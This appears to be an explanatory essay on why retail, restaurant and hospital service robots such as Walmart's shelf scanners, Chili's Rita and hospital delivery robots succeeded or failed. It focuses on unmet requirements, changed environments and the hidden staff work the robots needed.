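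Walmart gave few figures for results. John Crecelius, a senior vice president, told a reporter that the number of out-of-stock products had improved but would not say by how much, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). The available totals were 50,000 miles travelled, a million aisles and 500 million products scanned. At 150,000 products a pass, 500 million is about 3,300 passes, or roughly ten for each of the 350 robots in the earlier rollouts. A robot making two or three passes a day would finish ten within a week, so the total either covers a short period or counts products in some other way. Either way, it doesn't show how many shelves staff refilled.

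### Who gave which reason

Walmart ended the contract that November, when the robots were in about 500 stores (Skaff later said 600). It gave little explanation. In Reuters' *Walmart drops plans to use robots for tracking inventory* (2020), the company describes the robots as one idea it had tried, and promises to test others and to invest in its own processes and apps for tracking stock. It did not say that the robots missed things, cost too much or bothered anyone.

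Everything more specific came from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. They said that Walmart had found, in words quoted by The Robot Report, "different, sometimes simpler solutions that proved just as useful". They also said that more staff were walking the aisles to fill online orders, and that this work produced new data on stock problems. According to *Walmart scrapped plans to let these 6-foot-tall robots check inventory at stores* (Dean, 2020), a single source said that John Furner, Walmart's US chief executive, was concerned about how customers would respond to seeing the robots.

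Later accounts blurred the difference. Two weeks later, *Walmart drops Bossa Nova inventory program, highlighting retail robotics challenges* (Mirza, 2020) attributed to Walmart itself the claim that people could check stock as well as robots could.

Skaff, who refused to discuss Walmart in 2020, has since publicly supported the explanation about order pickers, saying on the podcast that his company had been "out-competed by the crowd". When pickers could not find an item, they scanned its price tag, which gave Walmart much the same signal as the robot did. As a founder, Skaff has a motive to blame events rather than his product. But his account fits what the unnamed sources said at the time, and it is unflattering for a robotics company to say that people put it out of business.

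The worry about shoppers seems a weaker explanation. Walmart kept its floor-cleaning robots, which worked in at least 1,800 stores, according to Chain Store Age. Its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, later put scanning towers in its aisles, so the explanation seems weak even if Furner objected only to a six-foot tower of cameras.

### Finding gaps and filling them

Vanian described the trial as a test of whether robots could monitor stock more cheaply than people. If that was all Walmart wanted, the goal was to find gaps on the shelves, and the scanners lost to a cheaper way of finding them. But Walker (2019), writing for Walmart, described broader goals, listing product availability, correct shelf location and accurate prices, and promising staff more time with customers. *Walmart scraps robotics plan* (Slav, 2020) reproduces a passage from the *Journal* that describes hopes of lower labour costs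 and higher sales. Finding a gap could raise sales only if someone then filled it.

The robot's contribution to filled shelves is a product of several terms:

$$\text{extra gaps filled} = N \times f \times u \times s \times r$$

*N* is the number of gaps that open in a day, and *f* is the share the robot finds. Of the gaps it finds, *u* is the share that nobody else would have reported in time, *s* is the share the back room has stock to fill, and *r* is the share that staff refill.

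In a hypothetical store with 200 shelf gaps a day, a robot finds 95% of them, the back room has stock for half, and staff refill 60% of those they can. With no other source of reports, the robot leads to 57 extra refills a day. If order pickers start reporting 70% of the same gaps, the robot adds only 17 refills, although it works exactly as before. Even a robot that found every gap would add only 18.

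Mike Graen, the podcast's host and a former Walmart employee, doubted that pickers were an adequate substitute. A picker discovers a gap on the shelf only after a customer has ordered the product. Pickers also visit mostly popular items, so a missing spice that sells once or twice a month could go unnoticed. The objection is fair, though a gap in that spice loses few sales. A gap matters more for a product like a printer cartridge, because a customer who needs one model can't use another.

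Walmart's trouble would probably have remained even if the robot had done its written task perfectly. That points to a requirement gap, unless the unpublished contract set targets for refilling. The evidence for an environment gap is stronger. The scanners were most valuable if nobody else was collecting the same information, but during the pandemic others were collecting it too. Walmart could have foreseen some of this, since it was already planning in 2018 to use 25,000 personal shoppers for grocery delivery by the end of that year (Walmart, 2018).

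Skaff described two payment models, first rental and later a sale with software fees, and neither tied the company's income to filled shelves. In the Supply Chain LEAD Podcast's *The Bossa Nova Shelf Scanning Robot Story (Part 2)* (2024), he explained that suppliers find this hard because any finance chief can calculate the value of replaced labour, but extra sales are difficult to separate from the effects of the season, the weather and everything else that changes in a shop.

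Graen's answer was to compare 30 stores that have the technology with 30 that don't. If a store's weekly sales still vary by 5% after allowing for the season, and the robot raises them by 1%, a trial would need about 390 store-weeks with robots and as many without for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That would take 13 weeks with Graen's 60 stores, or somewhat longer in practice, because a store that does well one week tends to do well the next. A small grocer would struggle to run such a trial. Walmart had hundreds of stores with scanners and thousands without, so it could have run one and may have done so.

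### The chains that kept Tally

Other retailers kept buying shelf scanners. The grocer Schnucks was expanding its use of Tally, a robot made by Simbe Robotics, from 16 stores to 62 when Walmart pulled out, according to Mirza. Schnucks had Tally chainwide in 2021, and BJ's Wholesale Club later did too, according to RoboticsTomorrow (2025). Harmons, a grocer in Utah, expanded its use of Tally from five stores to 17. In 2026, Tally also reached B&R Stores in Nebraska and SPAR in Austria.

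Target tested Simbe's Tally robot in San Francisco in 2016 but was not a customer five years later, Simbe told Fortune (2021). Fortune (2024) counted 29 retail brands working with Simbe, some of which were still running pilots.

Tally lasted longer than Bossa Nova's robot even though the two did similar work. Both were built to look for missing products, misplaced products and wrong prices, then alert staff, who would restock the shelves. Tally's software also plans routes for people picking online orders, the same workers who had competed with Bossa Nova's robot. But a Walmart video played on the podcast promised that Bossa Nova's scanners would help those workers too. Price could well matter, but the companies' announcements don't include one for either robot.

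The difference may have more to do with the retailers. Mirza notes that the largest ones develop competing technology in their own laboratories, and Walmart said it would invest in its own apps. A regional grocer is less likely to be able to do this. Some grocers also leave online orders to third-party shoppers, who may report missing products to the delivery company before the shop hears of them. A robot would then have more to find, but this is a guess, and none of the chains has given it as a reason.

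Simbe's own figures don't show how much Tally helps. The company has claimed that its robots can cut out-of-stock items by as much as half, which is an upper limit and not an average. RoboticsTomorrow's *Simbe's Tally Inventory Robot Deployed in Harmons Stores Following Pilot Success* (2025) reports that staff spend up to 30 hours a week checking shelves by hand. A robot could save many of those hours without anyone refilling a shelf sooner. The expansions are better evidence. Harmons had seen results from five stores before it chose to pay for 12 more, and if the chain mainly wanted those hours back, finding gaps is nearly the whole goal.

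### More people stopped, and clerks approached fewer of them

Retailers seldom publish figures for every step between a robot's work and a sale. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, measured most of them at a bedding shop in Japan. Their robot, Sota, was a childlike humanoid 28 centimetres tall that used a GPT-4 model for conversation. Over 12 days, the researchers alternated three conditions, with four days of each: no robot, Sota at the entrance greeting people and talking about products, and Sota on a tall white fixture with a sample pillow in front of it. They annotated video of what customers did.

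| | No robot | Robot | Robot on fixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 (0.73%) | 328 (1.50%) | 497 (2.48%) |
| Clerk approached them | 29 (19.7%) | 44 (13.4%) | 24 (4.8%) |
| Entered the shop | 47 (32.0%) | 66 (20.1%) | 47 (9.5%) |
| Had a clerk's help inside | 27 (18.4%) | 20 (6.1%) | 20 (4.0%) |
| Bought something | 17 (11.6%) | 18 (5.5%) | 13 (2.6%) |

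The percentages for stopping are shares of passers-by, and the percentages below them are shares of the people who stopped. Song and colleagues give the rates, and most of the counts can be calculated from them by multiplication.

The robot on its fixture more than tripled the rate at which people stopped, and it was the best of the three arrangements by number of people who stopped. It also had the fewest purchases, with 13 against 17 and 18 for the other two, but these counts are too close to rank. Counts of that size commonly vary by about four through chance, so the experiment could have missed a real change in sales of a quarter or more in either direction.

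Purchases per stopper fell from 11.6% to 2.6%, mostly because the count of stoppers included 350 additional people who were never likely to buy a mattress. The drop therefore makes the robot look worse than it was, as if it had driven buyers away. With the robot alone, clerks approached a smaller share of stoppers but more of them in total, 44 against 29, and the fall in the share could have been due to chance. With the fixture, both the share and the total fell.

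Interviews with the manager and five clerks help explain why. Many of the additional people who stopped were children. Groups of children without an adult made up 3% of those who stopped on ordinary days, 29% with the robot and 40% with the fixture. The number of adult-only groups that stopped fell from 112 on ordinary days to 81 with the robot and 89 with the fixture, though each condition covered only four days, so the fall may reflect differences between those days. The shop sells bedding that can cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen, and the manager said bluntly that it did not want child traffic.

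Clerks were also too polite to interrupt a customer who was talking to the robot, and Sota's pauses and mishearings made it hard to tell when a conversation was over. One clerk waited until a child had finished enjoying the robot before stepping in. The fixture probably made this worse by creating a small separate area at the door, where people could try the pillow, ask a question and leave satisfied.

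The researchers and the manager had agreed beforehand on the robot's role and what it would say. They left the handover from robot to clerk to the staff's judgement, because a script would have added to the staff's work. The robot therefore had a clear requirement to attract people, but no requirement covered the handover, which the shop depended on for sales. Song and colleagues suggest that the robot could announce that a clerk is coming, or show staff a one-line summary of the conversation, though they acknowledge earlier research in which customers reacted badly when a robot called a clerk. A smoother handover also wouldn't lead to sales when the people attracted are children, so the shop might gain more from raising the robot to adult height, as the manager proposed.

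### A serving robot that passed its test

The American restaurant chain Chili's made public the standard its robot had to meet, which few companies do. The robot, Rita, from Bear Robotics, led guests to their tables, carried food and dirty dishes, and sang "Happy Birthday". Wade Allen, head of innovation at the parent company, Brinker International, said in Dallas Innovates' *‘The Future of Dining’* that staff had to use the robot and that it had to perform its task correctly more than 99% of the time. Rita met both criteria in ten restaurants, and in April 2022 Chili's began adding it to 51 more.

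Chili's paused the programme that August. Kevin Hochman, chief executive since June, had reviewed the company's technology projects for their effect on sales and profits and for the effort they needed. He told analysts on a call that the robots were among the projects that lacked a "line of sight to a return on the business", according to Restaurant Business' *Chili’s is pausing its test of server robots*. Some months later, he told Business Insider that the robots were slower than servers, got in the way, and had not led to repeat visits or better working conditions.

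The word "correctly" in the published standard evidently did not cover speed. Staff had already complained during the trial that the robot was slow, and Chili's was reluctant to speed it up in case it spilled something, according to Restaurant Business' *Chili's workers find robots to be a helpful addition*. A robot that scored 100% on the standard would have been just as slow, so this is a requirement gap. Growing use of the robot didn't show a return either. In the spring, Allen had said it was too early to tell whether the robot affected how fast tables turned over.

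The guest surveys are hard to reconcile. Allen reported that 82% felt the robot had improved their experience, but CBS News' *Are robot waiters the wave of the future?* later reported that 58% of those surveyed said it had not. The larger rollout may have reached less enthusiastic restaurants, the novelty may have worn off, or Chili's may have asked a different question.

The standard was less clearly wrong when Chili's set it. The company said then that it wanted to make employees' jobs easier and give guests a better experience. Under Hochman the aims were sales, profit and speed, so the gap may have appeared only when the aims changed. But Hochman also judged the robot a failure on working conditions, one of the original aims, whereas Allen had heard from staff that it reduced their walking. An employee had to work with the robot throughout, so both may be right about different parts of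 a shift.

A Brinker spokesperson told Restaurant Dive that restaurants with the robot would keep using it despite the pause, and that the company had seen great test results.

### Whether cost explains these decisions

Chili's was short of money when it stopped using its robots. Its parent's restaurant margin had fallen from 16.9% to 10.3% in a year, and Hochman wanted to spend on kitchen equipment that would cook food faster. Walmart stopped using its robots during a pandemic. One could reasonably argue that each company had a working robot and decided it was worth less than it cost, without finding any fault in what it had asked for.

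One way to test whether price was the obstacle is to ask if the company would have kept the robot had it been free. If not, the robot was doing the wrong work or getting in somebody's way.

Walmart would quite possibly have kept Bossa Nova's shelf-scanning robots if they had been free. Its subsidiary Sam's Club expanded a shelf-scanning pilot in October 2020, a month before Walmart dropped Bossa Nova. In January 2022, Sam's Club announced that it would fit scanning towers to almost 600 robotic floor scrubbers already at work in its stores (Walmart, 2022), and it completed the rollout by October 2022. The staff time saved on cleaning floors already had to justify the cost of the scrubbers, so scanning added only the cost of the tower and its software. Skaff recalled that Bossa Nova's robots used to end up in the same aisle as Walmart's scrubbers, which suggests that two machines were making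 a trip that one could have made. A warehouse club differs from a Walmart Supercenter, but this is good evidence that the company still wanted shelf data and objected to paying for a separate robot to collect it. Cost seems the better explanation for Walmart's decision, with the order pickers making the data less valuable.

Chili's is different because Hochman complained that the robot was slower than a server and blocked the way, and a discount from Bear Robotics would not have fixed either problem. The robot must still have been of some use, since the company let restaurants that already had one keep using it, at little extra cost.

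Whether a robot is worth its cost also depends on what the company counts as a benefit. Li Zhai, who owns a noodle restaurant in Michigan, told CBS News that three robots let him run it with three people instead of five or six. At his figures of about $15,000 for a robot and $5,000 to $6,000 a month for an employee, the robots would pay for themselves in three to five months, leaving aside repairs. They led diners to tables, carried food and took away dishes, much as Rita did. Chili's had said from the start that its robots would not replace staff, so the return had to come from sales instead of saved wages.

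## The staff work that service robots depend on

Li Zhai's estimate that a restaurant robot pays for itself within months includes the wages it saves but not the time that the remaining staff spend on it. They load, unload and clean the robot, rescue it when it gets stuck, and explain it to people who have never encountered one. This work can be substantial in hospitals, where a delivery often needs a person at both ends.

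### One delivery from request to receipt

A transporter, whose job is to move things around the hospital, can collect a blood sample from a ward and hand it in at the laboratory. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes what changes if a robot makes the trip. The times below are assumptions from the paper's simulation.

| Step | A person carries the sample | A robot carries the sample |
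|---|---|---|
| Reaching the ward | A transporter walks there | A worker walks to the robot |
| Loading | 1 minute | 1 minute, plus about 2.1 minutes of coordination |
| Faults | None | 2% of trips, taking 12 minutes on average to fix |
| Journey | The transporter walks at 72 metres a minute | The robot drives at 54 metres a minute |
| Receiving | 0.8 minutes | A second worker walks to the robot and spends 0.8 minutes |
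| Cleaning | None | 2 minutes of staff time, then 7 minutes at a cleaning station |

The requirement "carry the sample to the laboratory" describes only the journey. Staff also have to do work before and after it, and whenever a fault interrupts it. On a real route, someone may also have to hold a door or call a lift. All this work would remain even if the robot drove perfectly, so if the hospital wanted to save staff time, leaving it out of the requirements is a gap.

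The table also shows when a robot saves any. Somebody walks to the ward in both cases, and loading and receiving take equally long, so those parts cancel. The robot saves the carrying. In exchange, staff coordinate with it, deal with its faults, clean it and send a second person to meet it. If *d* is the carrying distance in metres and *w* is the second worker's walk, the robot saves staff time only when

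$$\frac{d}{72} > 2.09 + 0.24 + 2 + \frac{w}{72}$$

The 2.09 is the average coordination time. Siwek and Świetlicka model coordination time as 2*e*^*Z*, where *Z* varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average is slightly above 2. The 0.24 is the expected repair time, given a 2% chance of a 12-minute repair, and the final 2 is the cleaning time. Multiplying through by 72 gives a carrying distance of about 310 metres plus the second worker's walk. Medication needs no cleaning in this model, which lowers the distance to about 170 metres plus the walk.

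If the laboratory is 500 metres away and the nearest free worker is 100 metres from it, a person would spend 6.9 minutes carrying the sample, while the robot would need 5.7 minutes of extra help from staff. The robot saves a little over a minute of staff time, but the sample spends nine minutes in transit instead of seven. If the laboratory is 300 metres away, using the robot takes about a minute and a half more staff time than carrying the sample by hand.

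Lifts strengthen the case for using a robot. In the model, a lift cycle takes 2.2 minutes plus 0.25 minutes per floor. If the robot saves a transporter a full cycle carrying the sample three floors, the break-even distance falls to about 100 metres plus the distance the second worker walks, provided that worker is already on the right floor.

A hospital can make *w* almost zero by having a nurse on the receiving ward unload the robot. The transporter then doesn't have to make the journey, but the nurse has to stop what she is doing. This is an improvement in total minutes, but whether the nurse sees it as one probably depends on what the robot interrupted.

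### The same robot on two kinds of ward

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied this question through ethnography, closely observing people at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. A blog post about the research, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, identifies the robot as TUG, a box-like machine made by Aethon. TUG finds its own way through corridors and lifts and announces when it has arrived.

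Staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine, and one called it "my buddy". Staff on the medical units resented it, and people on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying. Forlizzi told Scienceline's *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013) that caregivers there kicked the robot and cursed at it, while staff on the maternity ward decorated and serenaded it.

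Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the units' work. Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Traffic and clutter in the corridors also made it break down. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a short summary of the study, Boinot adds that the post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients and was always there to load the linen onto the robot.

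The robot was the same in each unit, so its design alone cannot explain why one unit welcomed it and another kicked it. The comparison cannot show which difference between the units mattered, because they differed in patients, workload, corridors and staffing. Giving the cancer ward its own linen loader for a month would have been a useful test. If the kicking had stopped, the lack of a loader would probably have been the cause, and if it had continued, the interruptions or the clutter would have been more likely causes.

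The contrast between the wards does not rule out a fault in the robot. TUG could not tell whether it had arrived at a good moment, and a robot that could might have worked well on both wards. As with the snoring guest and his bedside doll, more than one change could have been enough. A hospital that tested the robot only on a post-partum unit would have had good reason to buy it, but would have learned little about how it would perform on the cancer ward. The assumption that somebody is free when the robot arrives was close to true on the post-partum unit and often false on the cancer ward, which makes this an environment gap. There was also a requirement gap if nobody had asked for a robot that avoids interrupting urgent care.

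### Making way for a robot, and driving one

People who neither send nor receive a robot's deliveries can still do work that supports it. In *Hospital robot at work*, Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues (2012) studied RobCab, a robot that carried blood samples in a small Swedish hospital. According to Siwek and Świetlicka, the main finding was that staff treated the robot at different times as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a work partner.

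Ljungblad told Scienceline that the nurses at first saw RobCab as a potential obstacle. They warmed to it once it had taken over a simple chore, and one nicknamed it Kermit. According to the article, the nurses then had more time for individual care, though it gives no figure.

The trial took place on an orthopaedic ward, among people recovering from surgery who, as Ljungblad put it, "don't want to get run over by a robot". RobCab had sensors to detect anyone in its path but reacted late, so people could not be sure it would move aside. Some traffic jams occurred, and eventually people kept well away from it. A patient who waits by the wall for a robot to pass is doing a small piece of work for the laboratory's sample service, but a count of loading and receiving times would not include it. Ljungblad concluded that designers have to consider patients, visitors and cleaners as well as the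 staff who use the robot.

A nurse may also have to operate the robot. Välkky, a robot with a torso, arms and hands, spent part of 2023 on a neurological ward in Helsinki. A nurse in another room wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot with joysticks. Its tasks were handing out items, talking with patients and measuring temperatures, according to the City of Helsinki's *Välkky robot’s practical training at Laakso Hospital comes to end*.

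For *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024) held three focus groups with nurses as training began in May and interviewed six nurse operators, two managers and a patient that August. The nurses had hoped the robot would take over dull and physically heavy tasks. After using it on the ward, one said "there is nothing especially we can do with it". One manager had expected training to take a few hours, but it took weeks or longer. Most operators felt sick in the headset until the engineers adjusted it.

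Some of the trouble came from the wireless network. The head of nursing had asked repeatedly beforehand whether it would work, and everyone assured her it would, but the project team arrived to find no dedicated network. When the signal dropped, Välkky slowed or stopped and the trainers had to restart it. Training sessions moved, and the nurses had to rearrange their day around them. "My own work doesn't wait," one said. This was an environment gap, and it shows that an assumption can be false even after it has been written down.

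Moving Välkky from the laboratory to the ward took more people. The people walking with the robot held doors, called the lift and moved rugs out of its way. Somebody had to dress it in a protective gown before it entered the ward, and a designer on the team had sewn mitts for its hands. A nurse noticed that patients were comfortable when a nurse accompanied the robot but suspicious when a roboticist did. If that holds generally, a visit to take a patient's temperature would need two nurses, one at the controls and one at the bedside, although either could do the task alone.

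Nettleton and colleagues would object to judging Välkky this way. It was a prototype, the trial was meant to find out what such a robot might become, and they think "success" and "failure" are too crude for it. The engineers fixed problems overnight, and the nurses grew fond of the robot and more committed to the project. The researchers even recommend starting from what a robot can do instead of what health workers want it to do. That is reasonable when inventing a robot, but a hospital deciding whether to buy one has to start with the work it wants done and the staff hours it can spare. A remotely driven robot may still be worth those hours where distance protects the nurse, as it could with an infectious patient.

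### What the hospital pilots measured

Moxi, made by the Texas company Diligent Robotics, drives itself around hospitals with supplies, medicines and laboratory samples, and has an arm and a gripper. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) describes visits to three Texas hospitals that were trying it, and reports efficient deliveries, better productivity, more time with patients and a positive emotional response. The American Nurses Association produced the report in collaboration with Diligent, and all three hospitals had leaders committed to new technology. These facts don't make the findings wrong, but wards where staff would kick a robot, as some did with TUG, were unlikely to volunteer.

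*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis et al., 2026) reports results from this pilot and another. At one site, average deliveries grew significantly over four weeks. At the other, Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than staff remembered doing it themselves. It had covered 298 miles, equivalent to more than 15,750 steps a day.

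The steps presumably represent walking that nurses were spared. They would be a fair measure of it if each trip replaced a nurse's walk and nobody had to walk to the robot. Growth in deliveries is also hard to interpret. Staff may have learned to trust Moxi, or sending for one item at a time may have become easy, in which case the ward would be receiving the robot more often than it used to fetch supplies. Counting staff minutes per delivery, at both the sending and receiving ends, would settle the matter, and a hospital could limit those minutes in its requirements.

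Tietze and McBride recommend "balancing measures" alongside measures of process and outcome. A balancing measure shows whether an improvement in one place has caused trouble in another, for example whether faster deliveries have led to more interruptions.

In its four-week pilot, Moxi checked fall-risk signs as well as carrying things for nurses, and the signs came to match the electronic records in every case. Checking signs may suit a robot because it is repetitive and requires little from staff unless something is wrong.

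Georgadarellis and colleagues think good evidence on robots for nurses is still scarce. They watched nursing staff at a New England medical centre for 53 hours and identified 78 barriers to using robots, though they saw few robots in use. They conclude that robots currently suit auxiliary and background roles best.

A trial on a nuclear medicine ward measured how far nurses walked. Ohneberg, Warmbein and colleagues describe the plan to combine an autonomous robot with a communication app to spare nurses unnecessary walks and service tasks. Warmbein, Sehn and colleagues (2025) report in *First Integration of a Service Robot and a Communication Application* that the combination "worked well" on the ward. But according to Siwek and Świetlicka's summary, it had no direct effect on nurses' walking distances or stress over seven months. Nurses who made more walks reported more interruption and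 stress, so the project seems to have aimed at the right problem.

An observational study of one ward could easily miss a modest benefit, and Warmbein and colleagues ask for further research on cause and effect. Still, a robot can run reliably for months without shortening anyone's workday. If a nurse walks to the robot to load it and later walks to the patient anyway, the delivery has not saved the nurse a walk.

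### A simulated hospital with two robots

It is hard to vary only the timing of a robot's calls on a real ward. Siwek and Świetlicka did it in a simulation that replays 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg over 92 days, about 360 a day. Two robots work alongside 8 transporters at night, 30 by day and 24 in the evening, for a total of 496 staffed hours a day.

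For each request, dispatch software chooses between a person and a robot. A support-aware rule plays the current queue forward under each option, including the time that workers would spend loading, receiving and cleaning the robot. It then picks the option with the least predicted lateness, and prefers a person if the options tie. Siwek and Świetlicka measure lateness as

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j \max(0,\; C_j - d_j)$$

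where *n* is the number of requests, *C* is when a delivery finishes and *d* is its deadline. The weight *w* is 4 for a specimen and 1 for anything else, so a specimen that arrives five minutes late adds 20 to the sum.

They compared this rule with several others, including one that gives robots roughly the same number of requests at random. They tested each rule under 18 combinations of three conditions: how much of the time workers were unavailable, how old the software's information about them was, and whether the robots got help from the transporters, staff stationed at each location, or both.

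| Rule | Robot trips a day | Calls to staff a day | Trips starting with no transporter idle | Staff minutes released a day | Weighted lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.968 |
| Support-aware | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 11.9 | 1.081 |
| Random, similar number of trips | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 14.2 | 1.121 |
| Support-aware, only if workers are idle | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.5 | 0.994 |
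| Forecast that ignores support work | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 31.2 | 1.244 |
| Any robot that can be on time, if workers are idle | 40.8 | 100.0 | – | 204.7 | 1.804 |

The percentages leave out the conditions in which only stationed staff helped the robots.

The support-aware rule called people at worse times than the random rule did. It started 46% of its trips when every transporter was occupied, compared with 18% for the random rule, because a robot reduces predicted lateness mainly when the queue is long, which is when transporters are busy. Those same transporters then have to load the robot and meet it. Robots waited 6.3 minutes for each helper under the support-aware rule and 4.9 minutes under the random rule.

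Ignoring support made the choice of trips even worse. When Siwek and Świetlicka limited the forecast that ignores support to the same number of trips as the support-aware rule, its lateness was 1.170, worse than random. With transporters as the helpers, 95% of its trips carried urgent specimens and 96% arrived late. The predicted benefit of sending a specimen by robot was greatest when nobody was free to load it, and the software's goal did not account for staff.

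A simple remedy is an availability rule, which keeps the support-aware forecast but sends a robot only if one idle worker can load it and another can receive it. Under this rule, calls to staff fell by almost half, from 6.5 a day to 3.6, and lateness fell as well. Most of the improvement came from sending fewer robots. Each trip still needed about two and a half calls, and the staff time that the robots freed also fell by almost half.

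People working without robots still had the lowest average weighted lateness, but the difference arose when workers were unavailable 80% of the time. At 40% or less, the simulation showed no detectable difference between human transport and the support-aware rule. The share of late deliveries was also nearly the same, at 4.98% without robots and 5.16% with them. On average, the robots did little harm and brought little benefit, since 11.9 minutes is about 0.04% of the transporters' day.

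The rule that used robots most freed 205 minutes of transporters' time a day, or five minutes per trip, so many routes in Freiburg must be long enough for a robot to save time. But the rule also nearly doubled weighted lateness, and the time it freed was under 1% of the transporters' hours.

Even the number of minutes released can be a misleading measure of benefit. Where transporters helped the robots, the support-aware rule released 4.7 minutes of their time a day, yet they missed as much of their other work as they did without robots. The time was freed when they had nothing else to do, and the robots needed help when they were busy. Where stationed staff helped instead, the transporters got back 55 minutes a day for other duties, and staff across all 95 locations lost a total of 2.3 minutes. However, the model added 2,280 staffed hours a day at those locations, and it counted a nurse's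 lost minute the same whether she was tidying a cupboard or treating a patient.

Much of the model is based on assumptions. The Freiburg records do not show what each request carried, so Siwek and Świetlicka assumed that 40% were urgent specimens. When they halved that share, the timing problem remained, at 48% against 20%. They also assumed the deadlines, the speeds and the time each kind of help takes, and did not check the results against a real robot fleet. Simulated workers become unavailable for a fixed part of every half hour and answer every call, whereas real emergencies take several people away at once and real staff can ignore a robot. Siwek and Świetlicka expect both differences to make support a greater burden than in the model.

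Changes to the building could reduce the staff work a robot needs. When the simulated robot could leave its load in a receptacle with no one there to receive it, its disadvantage compared with human transport fell by about half, from 0.191 to 0.090 in the conditions tested. Making the robot as fast as a person widened the gap, because the software then sent it out more often and every trip needed help. A hospital might therefore benefit more from a lockable box at the laboratory door than from a faster robot, although the model leaves out the work of emptying the box.

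### Minders in shops and cafés

Outside hospitals, the helper is often someone employed to look after the robot. Robotics companies advertise for "robot wranglers", who set robots up, keep them charged and fix problems. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 research papers that mention such work. The work included protecting the robot and the people near it, stepping in when it did the wrong thing, steering it from a distance, explaining it to bystanders and cleaning up afterwards. Only two of the papers described people who took on the role without being assigned it. The example of nurses and porters who help delivery robots suggests that unassigned help is common, so researchers may not think of it as wrangling.

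Some of the team had put a humanlike robot to work in a Japanese hat shop, where it advertised at the entrance and encouraged customers to try on hats. During the field trial it had two minders. One, who usually had no background in robotics, stood in the shop, followed a manual of typical errors, and stopped the robot if a child ran towards it. The other was an expert who connected remotely when the manual did not cover a problem, such as a loose sensor cable or unexpected customer behaviour. Even the expert could not always find the cause quickly, and would then give the local minder a temporary fix before searching the robot's records.

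A hat-selling robot that needs someone standing by to stop it takes up at least as much staff time as having a person sell the hats. A trial can justify that, because the minders are also there to learn. The shop benefited from one earlier round of testing, when the team changed the robot's behaviour after the manager asked for one that would invite people in from outside. A commercial operator would hope to have one remote expert support many shops, but each shop needs its own minder if someone has to be there to catch a running child.

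The harm from leaving a robot unattended depends on how it fails. Porfirio's team ran talking robots at the front desk of a university building, with students nearby to reset them. A rare bug made a robot freeze mid-conversation while its arms kept moving. One day the person mainly responsible for watching the robots went to a meeting when nobody else was available, and returned hours later to find the robot stuck with its joints overheating. Restarting the robot had seemed like less work than looking for the bug, but that was only true while someone was there to restart it.

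At a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England, the bistro staff ended up looking after a robot barista. For *Faulty Coffees*, Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026) connected a talking robot to a coffee machine and offered residents a free cup a day for five weeks. The residents named the robot Basil, after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*. The researchers mainly wanted to study whether storytelling kept people coming back, but also to give staff more time with residents.

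Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people, most of whom came once. Staff repeated what it said when lunchtime noise drowned it out, and helped residents get the coffee into the cup. The researchers had added a tablet so that people could answer questions while the coffee brewed. The text was too small for some residents, and many did not know how to use a touchscreen, so staff helped them and found this very time-consuming. The tablet gave the researchers data but took up staff time that the robot was supposed to free.

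Wilson and colleagues interviewed only five residents and two staff members at the end, so they cannot say how many hours this work took. A few hours would have been enough to exceed the time saved on 44 coffees. One staff member used the robot a couple of times, then decided it was quicker to make their own coffee.

The team had planned carefully for technical faults. The system alerted them to errors, and they could repair the robot and its laptop remotely. But someone in the bistro had to switch everything on each morning, and the written instructions left out a step. Staff were stuck until they learned that a button at the back would reset the system. Not everyone learned this, and another staff member, setting the system up for the first time, did not know what to do when it failed. The team could not press the button remotely. In the second week, the coffee machine itself broke down,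 and a researcher had to mend it.

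## Workers, shoppers and children who acted outside the design

The bistro staff in Stockton were trying to help their robot barista. Elsewhere, people have ignored, misunderstood or attacked robots, often in ways the designers had not planned for.

Some people carry on as usual, for example by leaving boxes in a corridor where they have always left them. Others expect more than the robot offers, like a park visitor who presses an emergency button and assumes the police will come. Others obstruct the robot on purpose. Each case is an environment gap if the designers assumed that people would behave differently, but the remedies vary. Someone can move a box or explain what a button does, but how to deal with deliberate obstruction depends on why the person is doing it.

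All of this happened in the basement of one Danish hospital.

### Two robots in a narrow basement

In 2016, the hospital in Sønderborg installed two MiR Hook 100 robots, industrial machines that tow carts with a hook, without running a pilot. The robots were meant to spare kitchen staff from pushing heavy carts of dishes and cutlery. In May 2020, Kristina Tornbjerg followed the robots around, took guided tours with kitchen workers and interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports the main findings. Tornbjerg's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (Tornbjerg Eriksen, 2023), adds detail and compares the hospital with two others.

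The hospital kept the robots in the basement partly because it feared they would cause frustration and errors elsewhere. But the basement corridors were narrow, and the robots shared them with patients, clinicians, cyclists, workmen and porters driving trucks. Floor markings divided the corridors into a lane for pedestrians and cyclists and a lane for heavy traffic, and nobody had assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers marked out robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to stay in them.

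The markings showed people where to expect the robots, but the robots often drove down the middle of the corridor to get around people, trucks and things on the floor. The robots also stopped whenever a person or object came too close. This annoyed staff, who did not realise that the stops were meant to avoid hurting them.

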